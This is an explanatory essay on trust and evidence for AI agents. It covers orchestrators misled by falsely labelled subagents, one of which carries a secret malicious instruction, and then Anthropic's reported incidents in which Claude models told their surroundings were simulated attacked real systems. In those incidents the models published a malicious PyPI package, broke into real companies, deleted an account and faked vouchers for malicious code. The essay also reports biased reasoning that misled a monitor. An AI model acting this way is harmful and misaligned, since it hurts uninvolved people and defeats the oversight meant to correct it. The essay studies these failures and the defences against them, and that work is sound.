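To check, the agents asked Andy's Discord account, and they took its reply that it was still him as proof. A thief controlling the account would have given the same answer, so the reply had a likelihood ratio of 1, like the code sent to the Instagram attackers' own mailboxes. The agents then cited each other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account.

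The researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug refused because these were "authentication methods you control". That was a good reason, but it would also have led Doug to reject the real Andy. Neither agent could reach anyone outside the accounts in dispute, such as a colleague who could walk over to Andy's desk.

Doug and Mira happened to be right, and Meta's assistant was wrong thousands of times, but none of them had evidence that separated an owner from an impostor. The two agents defaulted to refusing, and the assistant defaulted to helping. Each default suits some situations, but refusing fails owners who can offer only their word, and helping fails owners whose accounts someone else is trying to take.

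### Names on other agents

Agents also rely on claimed identities when they deal with each other. An orchestrator agent may divide a large task among subagents and decide whose results to use. It sees a label for each subagent, which may name the underlying model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the label is false.

Their benchmark has 1,890 tasks, each with a built-in danger, such as a disk-cleaning script that deletes too much. The orchestrator can't change files, so it must choose among four subagents. One has a secret instruction to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more authority, while the other three work honestly for the user. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators with three kinds of agent software, and varied the labels on the subagents. A label could show a subagent's model, its tier (top-range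 or economy), or whether it came from the same model family as the orchestrator. The labels were true in some runs and swapped in others.

| False label | What the researchers measured about the risky subagent | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator obtains its response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | Its response governs what the system does | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | It receives part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
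| Tier | It is among the first to be consulted | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier | It carries out actions | 14.6% | 18.5% |

Swapping the family labels raised the chance of consulting the risky subagent by 49 percentage points, but the chance of following it by only seven. Some of the difference may not come from the labels, because in Mao and colleagues' worked examples, the models behind the four subagents change along with the label.

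When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice 72% of the time, averaged over the systems. Such contradictions occurred in only a minority of runs. The danger spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction came before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it came afterwards. Checking a subagent's credentials or advice is therefore of little use after a harmful action such as deleting files.

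Mao and colleagues also tested three defences, with only Minimax-M3 as orchestrator: hiding the labels, keeping the labels and proving them genuine, and forcing a check before any change to the files. Another language model scored the harm left at the end of the task, and the table gives those scores. Higher scores are worse.

| Agent software | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
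|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels genuine made the final harm worse with all three kinds of software, though the change in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. The researchers think the proof made the labels more persuasive. A certificate of a model's name is not evidence that its advice is good, since a genuine top-range model can still have a malicious instruction. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of the 24 scores across eight measures of vulnerability. But it did not improve final harm in two of the three kinds of software, so hiding labels seems to improve the orchestrator's decisions more reliably than it reduces the damage done. Mao and colleagues conclude that evidence should decide which subagent gets authority, before any action becomes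 irreversible.

### When a person's word is enough

An assistant that demanded proof of every claim would be of little use. People tell it that they are beginners, have a nut allergy or teach chemistry, and it gives better answers if it takes them at their word. In most of these cases, someone who lies mainly harms themselves by getting advice that doesn't suit them.

An unproven claim can be strong evidence. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant a detailed question about the dose of a medicine, and 100 of them are doctors or nurses. Ninety of those 100 mention their job, and nine of the other 900 falsely claim to be doctors or nurses. Of the 99 people who make the claim, 90 are telling the truth, so the claim raises the probability that someone is a doctor or nurse from 10% to about 91%.

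These numbers hold only while people have nothing to gain by lying. If the assistant starts to refuse everyone except professionals, others will learn to claim that they are professionals. Once 300 of the 900 do so, only 23% of the claimants are genuine. The same thing happened to Meta's assistant. Nearly every request to link a new address may well have come from an honest owner until instructions for abusing the assistant spread on Telegram.

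Whether to ask for proof depends on how much harm a liar could do compared with the benefit to a professional. In the example, helping everyone who claims to be a professional benefits 90 people and gives 9 liars something they shouldn't have. That is worthwhile on average if the harm from one liar is less than 10 times the benefit to one professional. Once word gets out, the harm would have to be less than a third of the benefit. A dose printed on the leaflet in every packet meets even this stricter limit, because a liar learns nothing new. Instructions that could help somebody poison other people exceed both limits, since one poisoning could outweigh any number of slightly better answers.

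An estimate of the harm also has to count repetition. Even with a $50 limit on refunds, 10,000 successful lies could cost $500,000. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that human support staff can fall for the same stories. But a story that works on one employee may fail on the next, and each employee can take only so many calls. An assistant gives much the same answer to everybody who has seen the video, and can do so at the same time. A limit on the number of address changes per day, with an alarm when requests jump, would have reduced the damage at Instagram even if the assistant's judgement had not improved.

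Account recovery is the hard case, because the harm falls on somebody who isn't in the conversation and the honest claimant may have no proof. A delay can help when the system can't judge who is honest. Suppose half of the people asking to link a new address are thieves. Agreeing at once is then worthwhile only if a theft does less harm than a recovery does good. Now suppose the system first notifies the old address and waits three days, and 95% of the real owners whose accounts are under attack object in time. For every 50 owners who get their accounts back, 2.5 thieves succeed, so the delayed process is worthwhile as long as a theft does less than 20 times as much harm as a recovery does good. The honest owner loses three days, which is still quicker than the weeks that The CyberSec Guru described.

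If a thief already controls the old mailbox, the notice will go to the thief, who will object to the owner's request. The system then faces the same puzzle as in the case of Doug and Mira. Disputed cases need evidence from outside both accounts, and probably a person to weigh it. That is expensive, but by then the delay has cleared most of the undisputed requests. People whose accounts were stolen told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human.

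Owners can also choose a stricter rule before any dispute arises. By turning on two-factor login, they in effect tell the company to distrust anyone who has only a plausible story. According to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message, the weakest version Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the May attacks. However, an owner who loses their phone will also have a plausible story and no proof.

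## What happens when a system is told its surroundings are simulated

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told several of them that they were working in a simulation with no internet access. A set-up mistake had left the machines online, and the models broke into real systems. Checking credentials would not have exposed the error, because the message did come from Anthropic.

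The agents that accepted false tool results in earlier experiments had been briefed accurately. These models were instead given a false briefing, which their accurate observations contradicted for hours.

### Four exercises with an open connection

The models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, which Anthropic uses to measure hacking skill before a release. In each exercise, a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its released products, to see what the models could do without them.

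After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found in 141,006 runs. The search had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an outside firm, Irregular, had built all four exercises.

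The case that worries Anthropic most involves Claude Mythos 5. In the fictional company's files, the model found a document saying that one user would regularly install a certain package from PyPI, the public library where most Python software comes from. Nobody had registered a package under that name, so the model decided to publish a malicious one and wait. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It eventually found an email provider with fewer checks.

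PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. One system leaked its credentials anyway, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet around it was simulated, because it didn't recognise the issuers of the security certificates and because the date was 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. A model's training data always end before anyone uses it, so a surprisingly late date is normal in real use.

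In one test, the software shut down an internal research model's target machine on schedule after 24 hours. The model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one that belonged to a real company. Hundreds of steps later, it recognised the company's name and stopped.

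Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target whose name nearly matched that of a real company. In four runs, it failed to find the flag and attacked the real company instead. In one run, it wrote that the website and its users were real but assumed they were part of the exercise, then copied their records and deleted an account.

In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work. It then took over a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

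| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | Whether it checked | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Never systematically | Time ran out while it prepared another package |
| Internal research model | The internet is a replica | At length, with the wrong result | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real, but the exercise includes it | Almost never | The company's system stopped responding |
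| Early Opus 4.6 | The machines belong to the exercise | Almost never | It used up its allowance of tokens |

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic said the false briefing had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. The models hadn't forced their way out, because the connection was open all along. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on that point.

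The explanation had some merit, because a model should give a lot of weight to its operator's description of a test, and designers of hacking exercises make their targets look real. But the evidence for what the models believed came mostly from their written reasoning. Critics objected that a model under pressure to finish a task may settle on whichever belief lets it continue.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" as a probable cause, alongside the faulty set-up. On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer analysis and withdrew the July account, writing that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let the model continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of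 a narrow task.

Comparing two explanations shows what was wrong with the reasoning. If a model told it has "no internet access" reaches something that looks like the internet, either somebody made a mistake in the set-up or somebody built a copy of the internet. The copy would need its own PyPI, payment pages, email providers and security companies. If mistakes occur in one exercise in 1,000 and copies in one in 10,000, the odds are ten to one that the internet is real. These rates are invented, and a model's experience might suggest different ones. Anthropic points out that many of its training exercises use simulated websites, so its models may lean towards thinking a website is simulated when they are unsure.

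Even a model that leaned that way should have hesitated. Suppose that harming strangers is 100 times as bad as capturing the flag is good. By the threshold formula used earlier for braking cars, the model should publish the package only if it is more than 99% sure that the internet is simulated. Anthropic's researchers paused the Mythos 5 record at an early step and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%, which is too high to go ahead under that threshold. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and, with no new evidence, lowered its estimate to 1% to 2% or less. It added that registering an account was not yet the harmful step.

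### The same evidence without the history

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly read only three results (1%) that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and took no position on the other 27%.

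The comparison overstates the bias somewhat, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the briefing and were answering a direct question, while the original model only volunteered remarks as it worked. Still, a briefing should mainly affect the overall conclusion. A careful reader could write that a certificate looked genuine and still conclude that the exercise was probably simulated, but Mythos 5 almost never did so.

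The internal research model was less one-sided. While testing its surroundings, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for fresh copies. When the researchers reran this stretch, the model concluded in 75% of reruns that it was in a simulation, so its original mistake was not a fluke.

The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to around 15% about 180 steps later and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. It jumped back to about 40% after the software replaced the older part of the record with a summary, which added no evidence. Telling the model that nobody outside would read its answer raised the share from 13% to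 27%.

Those answers show that the stated belief depended on the model's history and audience, but they don't show that the model was lying. Anthropic looked for signs of lying with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation described them as real. The tool sometimes makes things up, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

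A one-sided argument can also mislead whoever checks the model's work. Anthropic ran a monitor, another Claude model that reads records and flags dangerous behaviour, on the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which led it to treat the environment as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the internal research model's record, the monitor found the problem only because the model had written about the harm it had caused.

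### Changing the evidence and running the model again

In the most informative experiments, researchers edited the evidence at one point in a record and ran the model again from there, a method called resampling. When given better evidence, a system with an honest but false belief should change course, whereas a system that interprets evidence to favour its task should change its explanation and carry on.

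When Mythos 5 was about to settle on the PyPI plan, the researchers added technical signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

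When the researchers added a line saying that the address was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. This supports the idea that the simulation mattered to the model, but also suggests that it held on to any doubt that let it continue.

In July, the internal research model had looked the most responsible of the three because it stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran the record from the point where the model recognised that the company was real, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten steps gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 steps about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning prevailed each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The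 model always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so it needed different evidence. The table shows how often the model acted against the company when rerun from the point where it found the website.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login |
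|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large one. This fits a model that mistakenly believed it had permission better than one that didn't care. Opus 4.7 did not hold that belief firmly. It said it had authorisation 75% of the time when asked, but when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it did not. In the reruns, it raised the question of authorisation unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

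These reruns begin with a record that already contains many steps towards an attack, so they may exaggerate how readily a model would behave this way from the start. Anthropic also used other language models to grade most of the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Newer models and the limits of a copy

Anthropic built new exercises and had models work through them from the start. The only solution was outside the permitted area, on an imitation internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did something such as fake an identity, plant malicious software or break into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

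Anthropic warns against reading these figures as rates for ordinary use. Another AI program ran the exercises and was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a real task combines an impossible goal with unclear limits. Better test design also cannot fully remove the problem that a model is correct when it identifies the internet in one of these tests as fake.

In every severely harmful run, Mythos 5 said that some or all of its surroundings were simulated or staged. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted the infrastructure as real but called the people or companies bots or actors. The newer models also did severe harm only when they had said that the environment was simulated. The models may do harm because they judge their surroundings to be simulated, or they may reach that judgement because they want to take the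 harmful step. We can't tell which from how often the two occur together.

Training results give some support to the second explanation. When training the final version of Mythos 5, Anthropic omitted exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. In test scenarios, the released model's reasoning averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 2.8 for a version trained with more of these exercises. The exercises seem to have made the model interpret evidence more fairly.

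A false briefing about the internet isn't necessary for this behaviour. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

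In that run, Mythos 5 came closer to the truth than it had in the PyPI incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosts the project. It still took the developers for part of the test. According to AISI's August *Incident Report*, the institute can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

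Later reruns suggest that warnings work mainly before an attack begins. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns, but in only 13% when researchers had edited its notes to say that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI reached a similar result. The model often continued even after acknowledging that doing so would cause harm.

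Newer models did better in these reruns too, but the two organisations disagree about the reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its good results are weak evidence of how it would act on the real internet. In the original incidents, the models mistook the real internet for a test and behaved worse.

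An outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may help. METR agreed in September to examine the four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that the first agreement ran for eight weeks and gave METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December. Its October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assesses a different Anthropic document and relies on that document alone.

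### Instructions, reminders and a way out

The wording of the briefing made the mistake more dangerous. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, so a model that finds a connection can conclude from it only that the description was wrong or that the connection is fake. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" would still apply. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, list the permitted targets and confirm that each exercise has a solution.

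However, instructions have less effect as a model keeps working. Anthropic added a reminder to Mythos 5's record that only the named systems were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once 90% of the time. That fell to 55% if it had taken one step since the reminder, and to 40% after three steps. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model's own recent activity outweighed the instruction within minutes, which may also explain why its reading of the evidence became more one-sided during the run.

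Giving the internal research model permission to quit worked better. The researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made success impossible. When they reran it from the point where it lost its target, it quit within four steps every time. When they reran it from a later point, where it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten steps only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had looked eight times for the same way to end its task and found that it didn't work.

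Neither measure would protect outsiders if a model carried on anyway. Anthropic therefore also requires a closed network by default, which testers must check before each exercise, and a monitor that can end the run. A closed network would have prevented the PyPI upload no matter what Mythos 5 believed.
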